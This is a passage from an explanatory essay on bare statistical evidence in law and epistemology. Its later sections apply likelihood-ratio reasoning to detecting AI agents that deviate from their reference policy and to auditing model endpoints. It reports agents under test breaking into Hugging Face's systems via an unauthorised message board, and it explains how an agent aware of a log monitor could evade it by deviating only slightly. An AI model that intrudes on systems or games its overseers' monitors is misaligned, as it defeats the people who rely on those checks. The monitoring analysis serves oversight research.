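| Niedermeier and colleagues | Tracks alone | 73% | 30% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Official's conclusion | 75% | 60% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Program's conclusion | 78% | 54% |
| Tripp | Tracks alone | 77% | 37% |
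| Tripp | Attendant's log | 69% | 59% |
| Seok and Kim | Tracks alone | 75% | 40% |
| Seok and Kim | Official's belief | 74% | 79% |

The two replications are small, but they found an effect in the same direction as the earlier work. Tripp's participants thought the company was more likely to be responsible when the evidence was the tracks than when it was the attendant's log, yet they found it liable less often on the tracks. Misunderstanding the standard of proof cannot easily explain the results either, since both studies kept only people who had shown that they understood it.

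Tripp tested whether the reluctance depends on careful thought. Some students memorised a sequence of two colours while judging the case, and others a sequence of seven. She expected the harder task to prevent deliberation and so remove the gap in verdicts, and she read her results as mostly supporting this. In the versions with 80 per cent evidence, however, the gap was larger with the hard task (27 percentage points) than with the easy one (17). With only about a dozen people in each group, neither gap was statistically significant, so the question remains open.

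Seok and Kim's second experiment suggests that the stakes affect verdicts. Sixty students read the tracks version with an added paragraph saying either that a mistaken verdict would do the company little harm or that it would seriously damage its finances and reputation. Ninety per cent found the company liable when the stakes were low, compared with 57 per cent when they were high. The two groups' probability estimates did not differ significantly.

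A person who weighs the harm of mistakes would behave in roughly this way, because a more harmful wrongful finding calls for a higher threshold. But this does not explain the original gap, since the stakes were the same whether the evidence was the tracks or the official's belief. Seok and Kim did not vary the stakes and the kind of evidence together, so they could not test whether high stakes make people warier of statistics in particular. They suspect that the 90 per cent figure is too high, because this time the experimenter explained the standard of proof in person and may have nudged the students towards finding liability.

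### Statistics and knowledge

A similar gap appears when people judge what somebody knows. Friedman and Turri recruited 138 adults in the United States online and gave each one a short story. In one story, a woman named Abigail sees a man with a lottery ticket and correctly says it is a losing ticket. In the others, she sees a striped animal at a zoo or on a farm and correctly says it is a zebra, although her son suggests it might be a painted mule. Only 11 per cent of those who read the lottery story thought Abigail knew the ticket was a loser, while 78 per cent of those who read the zoo story and 73 per cent of those who read the farm story thought she knew the animal was a zebra.

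The difference between the lottery and the zebras remained when Friedman and Turri looked only at the 100 participants who said both that Abigail was justified and that she had some chance of being wrong. They looked at this group to test the obvious explanations for the difference, that people think beliefs based on odds are unjustified or could be wrong. Ebert and colleagues (2018) report that in earlier work by Friedman and Turri, about 80 per cent of participants said that someone could justifiably believe, on the statistics alone, that a ticket had lost.

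Lotteries are unusual because some ticket may well win, so Friedman and Turri ran another experiment, with 67 people and a different story. Mary sees a dancing bear in the street and wonders whether it is a person in a costume. In one version she considers the odds, and in the other she looks carefully. In both she rightly concludes that it is a real bear. Of those who read that she looked, 74 per cent said she knew, compared with 42 per cent of those who read that she considered the odds. The second figure did not differ significantly from an even split, so people were divided about whether odds can give knowledge in this case. Friedman and Turri acknowledge that a second look may have given Mary new information, which thinking about the odds would not.

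Researchers have concluded that people distrust inferences about individuals from the population they belong to, and are more willing to accept probabilistic evidence that is specific to the case. In Turri's *Knowledge attributions and lottery cases*, for example, people say that someone who learns that 99 per cent of all lottery tickets lose doesn't know that her ticket will lose. But they say she does know if she learns that her own ticket is 99 per cent likely to lose. They rate the likelihood of losing at 99 per cent in both cases.

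In Turri and Friedman's *Winners and Losers in the Folk Epistemology of Lotteries* (2014), people also tended to say that someone who had read a news report of the result knew her ticket had lost, but that someone relying on the long odds did not. No participant in these experiments was asked for a verdict. The results make it plausible that the same habit of mind lies behind both verdicts and judgements about knowledge, but someone could deny that Abigail knows and still be willing to award damages on the odds.

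### Whether the reluctance is justified

Ross writes that psychologists have "empirically vindicated" philosophers' judgements about bare statistics. The experiments show that other people make similar judgements, but they don't test whether those judgements are right. All the results are compatible with the argument in *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, that the judgements are wrong and that statistics alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction.

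Tripp draws the opposite conclusion, calling jurors' reluctance a grave error and hoping that courts can find ways to correct it. But the verdicts are errors only if proof requires nothing more than a probability above the threshold, which is the first of the three claims that generate the puzzle. Her data can't establish that claim, because they show only that jurors don't behave as if they accepted it.

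The experiments can still weaken a defence of the reluctance by showing what triggers it. If people react differently to the same statistic when it is reworded, or let a worthless witness sway their verdict, some of their reactions do not depend on the quality of the evidence. When two reactions are inconsistent, an experiment cannot show which one to give up. People may be too wary of statistics, or they may be too easily impressed by a person or a program that states a conclusion. In the second tyre-track story, for instance, the official's belief rests entirely on a technique that is right 80 per cent of the time, so his statement of that belief adds no evidence.

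None of these experiments involved an AI agent's log, but Turri's result suggests how much the wording of an accusation based on one might matter. An accuser could say that fewer than one in a thousand agents following the reference policy, the rule this agent claims to follow, would produce a log as improbable as this one. She could also say that this agent had less than a one in a thousand chance of producing such a log if it followed the policy. If all the agents work under the same conditions, the two statements report the same calculation. People might well find the second more convincing, but anyone who objected only to the first would be objecting to its wording.

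## How an AI agent is accused from the likelihood of its logged actions

Suppose an AI agent places orders for a company. The reference policy it claims to follow gives supplier X a 10 per cent chance of receiving each order. Of the 200 orders in the log, 38 went to X, whereas an agent that followed the policy would send 20 there on average. Someone who suspects the agent of favouring X can calculate how strongly the log supports the suspicion, and the same method applies to agents with far more complicated choices.

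### Scoring a log

The accuser needs a record of each action and the circumstances in which the agent took it, because a policy may give the same action different probabilities in different circumstances. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a log that also stores the probability of every action open to the agent at each step, so that somebody can score the actions later without running the agent again. The owner calculates these probabilities with the agent's own model, which works for finding a hidden mark that identifies the agent. An accuser would have to calculate them from the claimed policy instead, because if the agent had switched to another policy, its own probabilities would fit its new behaviour.

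When the reference policy is a language model, the accuser can calculate an action's probability by running the model over the recorded text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the accuser multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up the action.

The next step is to combine the scores. Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities produces an unmanageably small number, so statisticians add their logarithms. In the example, each order to X scores ln 0.1 = −2.3026 and each order to anyone else scores ln 0.9 = −0.1054. The total is

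38 × (−2.3026) + 162 × (−0.1054) = −104.6.

This corresponds to a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁶, which means almost nothing unless the accuser compares it with something. Every particular sequence of 200 orders is improbable. Even the most probable one, in which X gets no orders, has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1.4 billion.

One option is to compare it with the total under a rival policy. If R is the reference policy and Q the rival, then

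log-likelihood ratio = sum over all actions of [ln Q(action) − ln R(action)],

where each probability takes the circumstances into account. The probabilities of whatever happened in response to the agent's actions cancel out, because they are the same under both policies. If the rival policy sends 20 per cent of orders to X, each order to X adds ln 2 = 0.693 and each other order subtracts 0.118. The sum is 26.34 − 19.08 = 7.26, and e^7.26 is about 1,420. This is the likelihood ratio from the bus cases again. The log is about 1,420 times as probable if the agent sends 20 per cent of its orders to X as it is if the agent sends 10 per cent.

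The ratio depends on the rival policy. Against a policy that sends 30 per cent of orders to X, the same log gives a ratio of only 2.8, because the observed 19 per cent is about midway between 10 and 30. An accuser could also choose the rival after seeing the log, and choosing exactly 19 per cent would raise the ratio to about 1,510. That is a small gain, but a rival policy with thousands of adjustable parts could be made to fit almost any log.

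*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) formalises this as a test in which a supervisor flags the agent if the log-likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. For an agent that follows Q, the average ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far Q is from R. In the example it is 0.044 per order, or 8.9 over 200 orders. An agent that sent only 12 per cent of its orders to X would add about 0.002 per order, so the supervisor would need about 21 times as many orders to gather the same evidence. An agent that knows about the test can therefore avoid detection for a long time by deviating only slightly.

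An accuser with no specific rival hypothesis can compare the log's total surprisal with the total expected from a compliant agent. The surprisal of an action is minus the logarithm of its probability. For a compliant agent, the total over 200 orders averages 65.0, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The actual total of 104.6 is 4.2 standard deviations above that average. This method can miss a deviation that lowers the total. An agent that never used X would have a total of only 21.1, so it would pass a test for excess surprisal, even though a compliant agent would produce such a log only once in 1.4 billion times.

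Finally, the accuser needs a threshold. If she flags every agent that sends 31 or more of its 200 orders to X, the false-alarm rate (the probability of flagging an agent that followed its policy) is about 1 per cent. She would catch about 96 per cent of agents that send orders to X at a true rate of 20 per cent. A compliant agent sends 38 or more orders to X about 9 times in 100,000. More generally, if the accuser fixes the rival policy in advance, a compliant agent has a probability of at most 1/k of producing a likelihood ratio of k or more against itself.

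All these figures assume that the agent makes a separate random choice for every order. If it instead chose a supplier once for every ten orders, still with a 10 per cent chance of choosing X each time, it would send 40 or more of 200 orders to X about 13 per cent of the time, and the log would be unremarkable. The prosecutor in *Collins* made the same mistake of assuming independence.

### Three kinds of accusation

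The supplier log supports the accusation that the agent's actions, taken together, are too improbable under its reference policy. This whole-log accusation differs from a group accusation, which doesn't use the agent's own log, and from a single-action accusation, which is that one particular logged action was a deviation.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. If someone picked one of the 1,200 at random and accused it of taking part based only on its membership of that group, the accusation would be right with probability 700/1,200, or about 0.58. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments,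 so the probability would be far lower for an agent picked from all of them.

The supplier log can yield nearly the same probability. Suppose one purchasing agent in 1,000 sends 20 per cent of its orders to X and the rest comply with the policy. The prior odds that any particular agent deviated are 1 to 999. A likelihood ratio of 1,420 raises them to 1,420 to 999, which is a probability of 0.59. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, but an accuser has to assume one, because treating the 9 in 100,000 as the probability that the agent is innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

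To assess an accusation about a single order, suppose a fault causes the extra orders to X. The fault sends one decision in nine to X whatever the policy would have chosen, and the agent makes the other eight properly. In 180 decisions, the fault would send 20 orders to X and the policy would send 16 of the remaining 160, for a total of 36, or 20 per cent. The probability that the fault forced any given order to X is therefore 20/36, or about 0.56. Of the 38 orders to X in the log, about 21 were forced and 17 were not.

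All three accusations are a little more probable than not, so anyone who would accept one and refuse another needs a reason other than the probability. The single-action accusation is especially hard to classify because its evidence comes from the agent's own log, but the accuser treats each order to X as one of a group of orders that are mostly deviations, much as Cohen treated the spectators at the rodeo. An accuser who objected to all 38 orders would be wrong about roughly 17 of them.

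A longer log would not solve this. After 20,000 orders at the same rate, the accuser could be practically certain that the agent was not following its policy, yet each order to X would still have been forced with probability 5/9. Better evidence about a particular order would have to come from outside the log, such as from re-running the agent with the same random seed. Nor can the accuser tell from the log that some orders were forced and others were not. An agent that gave X a 20 per cent chance every time would produce any given log with the same probability as the faulty one. Such an agent would be using the wrong rule for all 200 orders, including the 162 that went elsewhere.

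A single action can still be strong evidence if the policy almost never allows it. Suppose the fault is the same but the policy gives X only one order in 1,000. Then the probability that a given order to X was forced is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 8/9 × 0.001) = 0.99.

So the weakness of the accusation in the original example comes from the policy, which permits orders to X fairly often.

### Tests on model endpoints

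Most tests based on this kind of reasoning check companies that serve language models, rather than agents. A customer pays for a named model and sends requests to an endpoint, the address at which the company provides it. The company could save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) take the honest hypothesis to be that, for every request, the endpoint's replies have the same probabilities as the advertised model's. They also consider a company that sends a random share of requests to a substitute model, a case with the same structure as the fault in the supplier example.

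Such substitutions can be hard to detect from the text alone. Cai and his colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish several models from their quantized versions, which store the models' numbers less precisely to save memory. The classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers got stronger evidence from token probabilities, but many companies don't reveal these.

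In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to check whether an endpoint is running the model it advertises. The auditor sends a prompt to the endpoint once and to a local copy of the advertised model 100 times. She scores each reply by how far down its words tend to come in the local model's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the endpoint's reply among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. She repeats this for 100 prompts and tests whether the ranks are evenly spread. The test should wrongly flag an honest endpoint 5 per cent of the time.

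The researchers varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all, and averaged the test's detection rate over those shares. For three models with 4-bit quantization, the averages were between 0.39 and 0.64. With the milder 8-bit quantization, which the test mostly missed, they were between 0.05 and 0.13. On live commercial endpoints, the test flagged two companies' versions of one Llama model in more than 95 per cent of trials, but this shows only that their output differed from the local copy's.

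An older test that compares replies character by character flagged one company's Mistral endpoint in every trial because each reply was missing a space at the start. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint in 21 per cent of trials. The replies had been extremely improbable under the reference model, as the test measured them, for a reason unrelated to which model wrote them.

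Honest companies serve the same model in many ways. They may change its temperature, a setting that controls how readily it picks less likely tokens. They may penalise repetition, or add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the customer doesn't see. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test whether an endpoint's replies fit any of a range of legitimate configurations. Their test has four steps:

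1. Run the advertised model over each reply and add up how far the surprisal of its tokens exceeds what the model would lead one to expect. Divide the total by its standard deviation to get the reply's score.
2. Find the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to adding up to zero, and use the scores at that temperature. This removes differences that affect all the replies together.
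3. Count the replies that still score above 3.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, the auditor simulates honest audits under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that 95 per cent of them stay within, and takes the largest of these counts.

The first step is the same calculation that put the supplier log 4.2 standard deviations above expectation. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one honest reply in 740 would exceed 3, and a threshold of one such reply in 200 would be enough. Mei and colleagues needed thresholds of between five and eight such replies. Ordinary differences in how companies run a model can thus make improbable replies much more common than the textbook calculation predicts, so one reply with a score above 3 is poor evidence against an endpoint.

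The researchers tried the test on 26 honest endpoints that served one of two models with no known peculiarities. They used short replies of at most 30 tokens and longer ones under each company's default settings. To imitate dishonest companies, they mixed replies from other models into the genuine ones. The table gives the highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint, and the detection rate for each model's main substitute when the substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 requests.

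| Advertised model and replies | Highest false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, longer | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-31B, longer | 0.069 | 1.00 |

Across all the substitutes tested, the detection rate was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 settings. The test failed most clearly on Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the advertised Qwen model, when it was served from the developer's own platform. With longer replies, the test caught this substitute at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. The same release was much easier to detect when another company served it, so how a company serves a model can affect detection as much as which model it is.

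The rate of false accusations depended heavily on which configurations the researchers included. When they left out the settings that penalise repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of audits that used short replies. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with longer ones. Someone accusing an agent would likewise have to decide which instructions and settings count as following the policy, and a mistake could make an honest agent look guilty.

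*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) is closer to the supplier example because it examines a model's choices rather than its text. The test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it calls. Models have stable preferences among equivalent tools. With 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

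They also tested five models under three added system prompts, giving each test 15 chances to produce a false accusation. The tool-choice test produced one, the rank-based test eight and the character-by-character test ten. Adding a system prompt of a single space was enough for the character-by-character test to wrongly flag three of the five models. A company could pass the tool-choice test by serving the genuine GPT-4o for half the requests and GPT-4o-mini for the rest. The researchers caution that a flag is not proof of misconduct. They ran all these tests by sending prepared requests to models, either on their own machines or through endpoints, and did not test agents doing ordinary work.

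### Tests on acting agents

There is less work on agents that carry out tasks. An early example, *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), describes a detector for attacks that tamper with the images a program receives while playing a video game. The detector learns how likely each move is to follow the one before in normal play, and measures how far a new game departs from that pattern. In Pong it detected all five kinds of attack without a false alarm, but it did less well in Freeway, where the attacks changed fewer of the program's moves. An attacker who interfered only occasionally could avoid detection. The supplier test has the same weakness, because an agent that deviates slightly leaves little evidence.

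*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for identifying which model is running a coding agent. The researchers gave agents prepared programming tasks and recorded behaviour such as whether they tested their changes and how they recovered from errors. They used 24 models with three harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. When the method had reference records for every possible model, it named the correct one 91 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the harness. When the model might be one without records, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. The method needs separate records for each harness because the same model may behave differently in another one.

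*E-valuator* (2025) comes closer to continuous monitoring. It checks an agent's actions as they happen and controls the false-alarm rate, but it flags runs that are likely to end in a wrong answer. An agent can fail at a task while following its policy, or succeed by breaking it, so an alarm is not an accusation that the agent deviated from its policy.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between judging one action and judging a whole log. The study compared a model before and after training that rewarded it for completing tasks with many steps. It used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands to a computer. Under the original model, the trained agent's actions had an average surprisal of 12.20, against 10.25 for the original model's own actions. The two ranges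 overlapped so much that a single action would rarely show which version had produced it.

Over whole runs, however, many small differences added up. In the trained agent's successful runs, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the trained version reached about 228, which is a likelihood ratio of roughly 10⁹⁹. This ratio is not exactly comparable with the surprisal figures, which cover only the text of the actions, because it also includes the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Still, the two measures illustrate how a log can be overwhelming evidence of a changed policy when hardly any action in it looks unusual.

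In the same study, the log-likelihood ratio for the original model's own successful runs was about 26, again in favour of the trained version. A ratio that large should almost never arise by chance, given the limit of 1/k on misleading ratios. Looking only at successful runs could explain it only if success were astronomically rare. The researchers may have scored the runs at a different temperature, or under other settings, from those used to generate them. An accuser who took the figure at face value would have a likelihood ratio of about 200 billion in favour of a false accusation.

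## Answers that stay within probability theory

Ordinary probability theory gives some reasons to distrust bare statistics, even for someone who doesn't believe that individualised evidence has a special property. The fleet figures might not help to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. The probability of 0.8 might be wrong, because it depends on a doubtful choice of group or model. The lack of any other evidence might be a sign that the accusation is false. These reasons all concern accuracy, and Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, complains that opponents of bare statistics have seldom offered such reasons. He thinks that statistics alone should be enough for a verdict.

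### Evidence that discriminates

If evidence is just as probable when an accusation is false as when it is true, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. The count at the rodeo comes very close to this. Suppose that before anyone counted, each of the 1,000 people in the seats was equally likely to have paid or not, independently of the rest. If A climbed the fence, a total of 501 gatecrashers requires exactly 500 among the other 999 people. If A paid, it requires 501 among them. The likelihood ratio is therefore

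P(500 of the other 999) / P(501 of the other 999) = 501/499 = 1.004.

The witness's report that the bus was blue has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it distinguishes between the two possibilities, while the count hardly does.

Some legal scholars build likelihood reasoning into the standard of proof. Sullivan (2019), in *A Likelihood Story*, treats every burden of persuasion as an application of it, and argues that this justifies hostility to bare statistics. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, replaces the 0.5 threshold in civil cases with a ratio that compares the two parties' accounts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their argument, an accuser could present the same figures whatever the defendant had done, so the figures have no value as evidence against him.

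Using only the ratio would also spare courts from choosing a prior probability of guilt. If a court treats guilt and innocence as equally likely, it starts every trial at 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of innocence. If it instead divides the probability equally among everyone who could have committed the crime, it has to decide who those people are.

But a court that ignored priors would make serious mistakes. John Puckett's DNA match had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 million, but the probability that he was the source was only about 0.4 if two million men could have left the sample. A more plausible account therefore requires both a high probability that the accusation is true and a high likelihood ratio. Even this account doesn't match everyone's reactions. The tyre tracks in Wells's experiment had a ratio of 4, like the log entry, and most of his mock jurors still refused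 to find the company liable.

Cheng's version also depends on which accounts the court compares. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove two independent facts and shows that each has a probability of 0.7. The probability that both are true is 0.49, so she would lose under a threshold of one half, although she proved each fact separately. Cheng would compare her account with each alternative in turn. The alternatives are that only the first fact is true (0.21), only the second is true (0.21), or neither is true (0.09). Her account is more probable than each of these, so she wins. Urbaniak (2019) objects that the defendant could claim that at least one of the facts is false, which has a probability of 0.51. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Alex Stein also criticise Cheng's model in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013). They would have courts ask which party's story is more plausible,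 without using numbers.

### Tracking the truth over many cases

The same reasoning can also support the use of statistical evidence. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, asks whether letting algorithms decide legal cases is wrong in principle. He traces people's unease to the intuition that showing something about many people like you is very different from showing it about you. One way to defend that intuition is to require that the court would have reached a different belief if this defendant had been innocent. Chiao prefers to judge a method of reaching verdicts by how well it separates the guilty from the innocent over many cases. He calls this diagnosticity and measures it as one would for a medical test, by the share of guilty people the method catches and the share of innocent people it clears.

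Take the rule "convict anyone who was in the prison yard". Applied to the 100 prisoners, it catches all 99 attackers but fails to clear the one innocent man. Chiao then supposes that investigators also have reason to suspect the 9,900 people in the surrounding town. The rule still catches the 99 attackers and convicts one innocent man, but now it clears 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. That is 99.99 per cent of them, although Chiao gives 99 per cent. In terms of likelihood ratios, the two situations look like this:

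| People under suspicion | Prior odds of guilt | Likelihood ratio of being in the yard | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prisoners | 99 to 1 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 10,000 prisoners and townspeople | 99 to 9,901 | 9,901 | 99 to 1 |

Chiao concludes that how well the rule tracks the truth depends on what investigators know at the start. He adds that a method should get no credit for ruling out people whom nobody seriously suspected. To decide an individual case, he suggests considering what would happen if everyone in the same position received the same verdict. Convicting all 100 prisoners would produce 99 correct verdicts and one wrong one, and acquitting them all would do the reverse. Whether to convict then depends on how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal.

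This is close to Shaviro's argument about the bus company and faces a similar difficulty. Convicting everyone in the yard produces the most correct verdicts but doesn't distinguish between any two prisoners. That won't satisfy someone who thinks tracking the truth means distinguishing between them. *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* takes this view. It also explains tracking in terms of probability, but it sets conditions on likelihoods and concludes that a bare statistic is not adequate evidence about an individual. It contrasts this view with process reliabilism, which judges a belief by the reliability of the process that produced it and would allow a bare statistic to give someone knowledge.

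### The same fact as a prior and as evidence

Chiao's example is a problem for anyone who thinks proof requires a high likelihood ratio. Presence in the yard is either worthless or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on which of the two descriptions is used, but the probability of guilt is 0.99 either way.

The same move is possible in the bus case. Guerra-Pujol (2014), in *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof*, reads the decision in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* as a rule that prior probabilities alone never prove a case. But he also says that one might start with even odds that the bus was Rapid Transit's, before learning about the timetable and the franchise. Both would then be evidence.

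We can calculate the strength of such evidence in the textbook version. Suppose you know that one company has 80 buses and the other has 20, but not which is which, and that every bus was equally likely to hit the pedestrian. You then learn that the Blue Bus Company is the larger one. The probability that it would be the larger company is 0.8 if a blue bus hit her and 0.2 if a red bus did, so the likelihood ratio is 4, the same as the witness's. If you had known each company's fleet size from the start, your prior odds would already have been 4 to 1, and the fleet sizes would not have counted as further evidence.

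The likelihood ratio of the rodeo count also depends on the starting assumptions. If each person in the seats had started with a 10 per cent chance of being a gatecrasher, the prior odds against A would have been 1 to 9, and learning that 501 people had not paid would have a likelihood ratio of about 9. Christian Dahlman (2020) accordingly argues that, on plausible assumptions, bare statistics have ratios well above 1. Marcello Di Bello (2019) thinks that the ratio in the rodeo and prison cases is strictly unknown, because it depends on which background information is included.

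Even evidence that every court would admit can have a likelihood ratio of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a witness saw a murder suspect driving into a small town before the killing. The prosecution says he came to commit the murder, and the defence says he came to visit his mother. The drive is equally probable on either account. The sighting still matters, because he could not have committed the murder if he had been somewhere else.

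A defender of the likelihood account could insist that courts first settle what both sides agree on, such as the fleet sizes, and then look for evidence that favors one side given those facts. This rule would give the fleet figures a likelihood ratio of 1 and the witness a ratio of 4. But calling the fleet sizes "background" does not justify the rule. The most natural justification is that the accident led to the witness's report, while the fleets would have been the same without it. This is a claim about causes, which cannot be derived from the probabilities alone.

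### Choosing a group and a model

Another way to resist the verdict is to deny that 0.8 or 0.99 is the right probability. The reference-class problem is that anyone accused on the basis of a group's record also belongs to many other groups, whose records may differ. If 3 per cent of smokers and 0.1 per cent of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer, neither figure gives the risk for a smoker who exercises regularly.

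Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson applied the reference class problem to Charles Shonubi's case in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). The prosecution compared him with other Nigerian heroin smugglers at Kennedy Airport. He was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and statistics on toll collectors would have suggested that he had smuggled much less. In the rodeo case, an accuser could likewise consider people with a history of trespassing instead of everyone in the seats.

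The toll collectors are an easy case, since nobody has data suggesting that collecting tolls affects how much heroin a smuggler carries. James Franklin (2011) proposes using the group that shares every feature the data show to be relevant, but often nobody has measured that group. Redmayne (2008) objects that the problem also affects individualised evidence. The witness who saw the bus might belong both to the class of people who give detailed descriptions and to the class of nervous people, and one class may be more reliable than the other. The reference-class problem therefore can't by itself explain why people trust the witness more than the fleet figures.

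Kotsoglou (2022) argues in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that better statistics would not help, because requiring evidence specific to the defendant is a political decision that reflects the value of personal autonomy. If so, no choice of group could satisfy the requirement, and the objection to bare statistics is not about their accuracy.

Even with the group fixed, the probability depends on a model of how the event came about. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* argues that the usual figure of 0.8 tacitly assumes that each of the 100 buses was equally likely to crash. Suppose someone has scribbled in a library book, and the only suspects are Annie, who owns 80 pens, and Bob, who owns 20. Without other information, the probability that Annie did it is 0.5, not 0.8, because one of them decided to scribble and then picked up a pen. The same reasoning could apply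 to a bus accident caused by one company's carelessness. The table shows how much the answer varies with the details, always with 80 blue and 20 red buses.

| How the accident came about | Probability of a blue bus |
|---|---|
| Every bus was equally likely to crash | 0.80 |
| The head of one company, equally likely to be either, planned the crash | 0.50 |
| One company, equally likely to be either, has a policy that gives each of its buses a 5% chance of crashing, and exactly one bus crashed | 0.16 |
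| The same, but with a 1% chance | 0.69 |

The figure of 0.16 is counterintuitive, but it follows from the probability of exactly one crash under each hypothesis. If the Blue Bus Company had the dangerous policy, we would expect four crashes, and the probability of exactly one would be 80 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷⁹ = 0.070. If the other company had it, we would expect one crash, and the probability of exactly one would be 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.377. The probability that the bus was blue is then 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.377) = 0.16.

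These possibilities matter in a real lawsuit, where nobody guarantees that the simplest model is correct, and Shonubi's case depended partly on them. The statistician Michael Finkelstein objected that smugglers probably carry more as they gain experience, so Shonubi's earlier loads may have been smaller. Judge Weinstein answered that beginners practise by swallowing grapes and are more likely than experienced smugglers to get caught. The data didn't record how many trips each smuggler had made, so nobody could test either suggestion. In later analyses, the evidence for a total above 3,000 grams was unstable because a few unusually large loads affected it heavily. But the estimated total was above 1,000 grams even under the interpretation of the data most favourable to Shonubi. Weinstein had found a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams, so doubts about the model do not fully justify the appeal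 court's refusal to accept any estimate.

DNA evidence is open to similar doubts. The 1 in 1.1 million in Puckett's case did not include the probability that someone had contaminated the sample or mixed up two tubes. If such a mistake would produce a false match with an innocent man once in 10,000 cases, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.1 million to about 9,900. A jury given an exact figure for one source of error may overlook a larger one that nobody has measured.

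Some philosophers take "naked" to mean that a case rests on a single line of evidence, so that one mistake would destroy it, and they think this is the main problem with bare statistics. A second laboratory's report protects against a mistake by the first laboratory, but not against a sample that came from the wrong person. Testing another sample from the scene would guard against that too. Repeated tests would not help if the scientific theory behind them were wrong. This explanation fits the observation that a verdict seems more acceptable as different kinds of statistics accumulate against a defendant. It also implies that courts should worry about a lone eyewitness, whose testimony is also a single line of evidence.

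Doubts about a model might leave reasonable people with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. A court could then find against a defendant only if every reasonable estimate exceeded the threshold. For the bus company, estimates between 0.16 and 0.8 would not meet that test. This rule still treats proof as a matter of probability, but it requires a way to decide which estimates are reasonable.

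### The evidence nobody produced

A pedestrian who sues with only the fleet figures has apparently found no other evidence, such as paint on her clothes, a driver's record or a passenger who remembers the accident. In *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories* (1979), the legal scholar David Kaye argued that this lack of other evidence should make a court suspicious and lower its estimate of the probability.

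The effect can be large. Suppose that if a blue bus hit her, there was a 90 per cent chance that she would find more evidence, and a 10 per cent chance that she would come to court with the fleet figures alone. Suppose also that if a red bus hit her, there was a 50 per cent chance that she would sue the Blue Bus Company on the fleet figures alone. Then the fact that she has no other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. It reduces the odds of a blue bus from 4:1 to 0.8:1, and the probability from 0.8 to 0.44. With starting odds of 4:1, the odds fall below 1:1 whenever she is more than four times as likely to bring such a case if the bus was red as if it was blue.

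Judge Richard Posner made a similar argument in *Howard v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a customer who had slipped on spilled soap. He considered a plaintiff who sues a bus company only because it owns 51 per cent of the buses on a road. Posner argued that this plaintiff either investigated and found that the other company's bus had hit him, or did not investigate. In the first case he deserves to lose, and because that may be what happened, the probability that the defendant's bus hit him is below 51 per cent. In the second case, Posner thought that a court should not spend public resources on a claim the plaintiff had not bothered to investigate.

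Only the first half of Posner's argument is about probability. The second half would apply even if the plaintiff's failure to investigate had no bearing on which bus hit him. Dale Nance (2016) likewise treats completeness as a requirement, arguing that a defendant should not be liable when evidence one would reasonably expect is missing.

Missing evidence can also count against the defendant. If Rapid Transit had evidence that its 12:45 bus was somewhere else, one would expect the company to produce it. The Michigan court reasoned this way when it required Hertz to answer the Kaminskys' 90 per cent figure. Kaye's argument therefore supports the bus company only if the pedestrian was the one who could have found out more.

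### When there is nothing more to find

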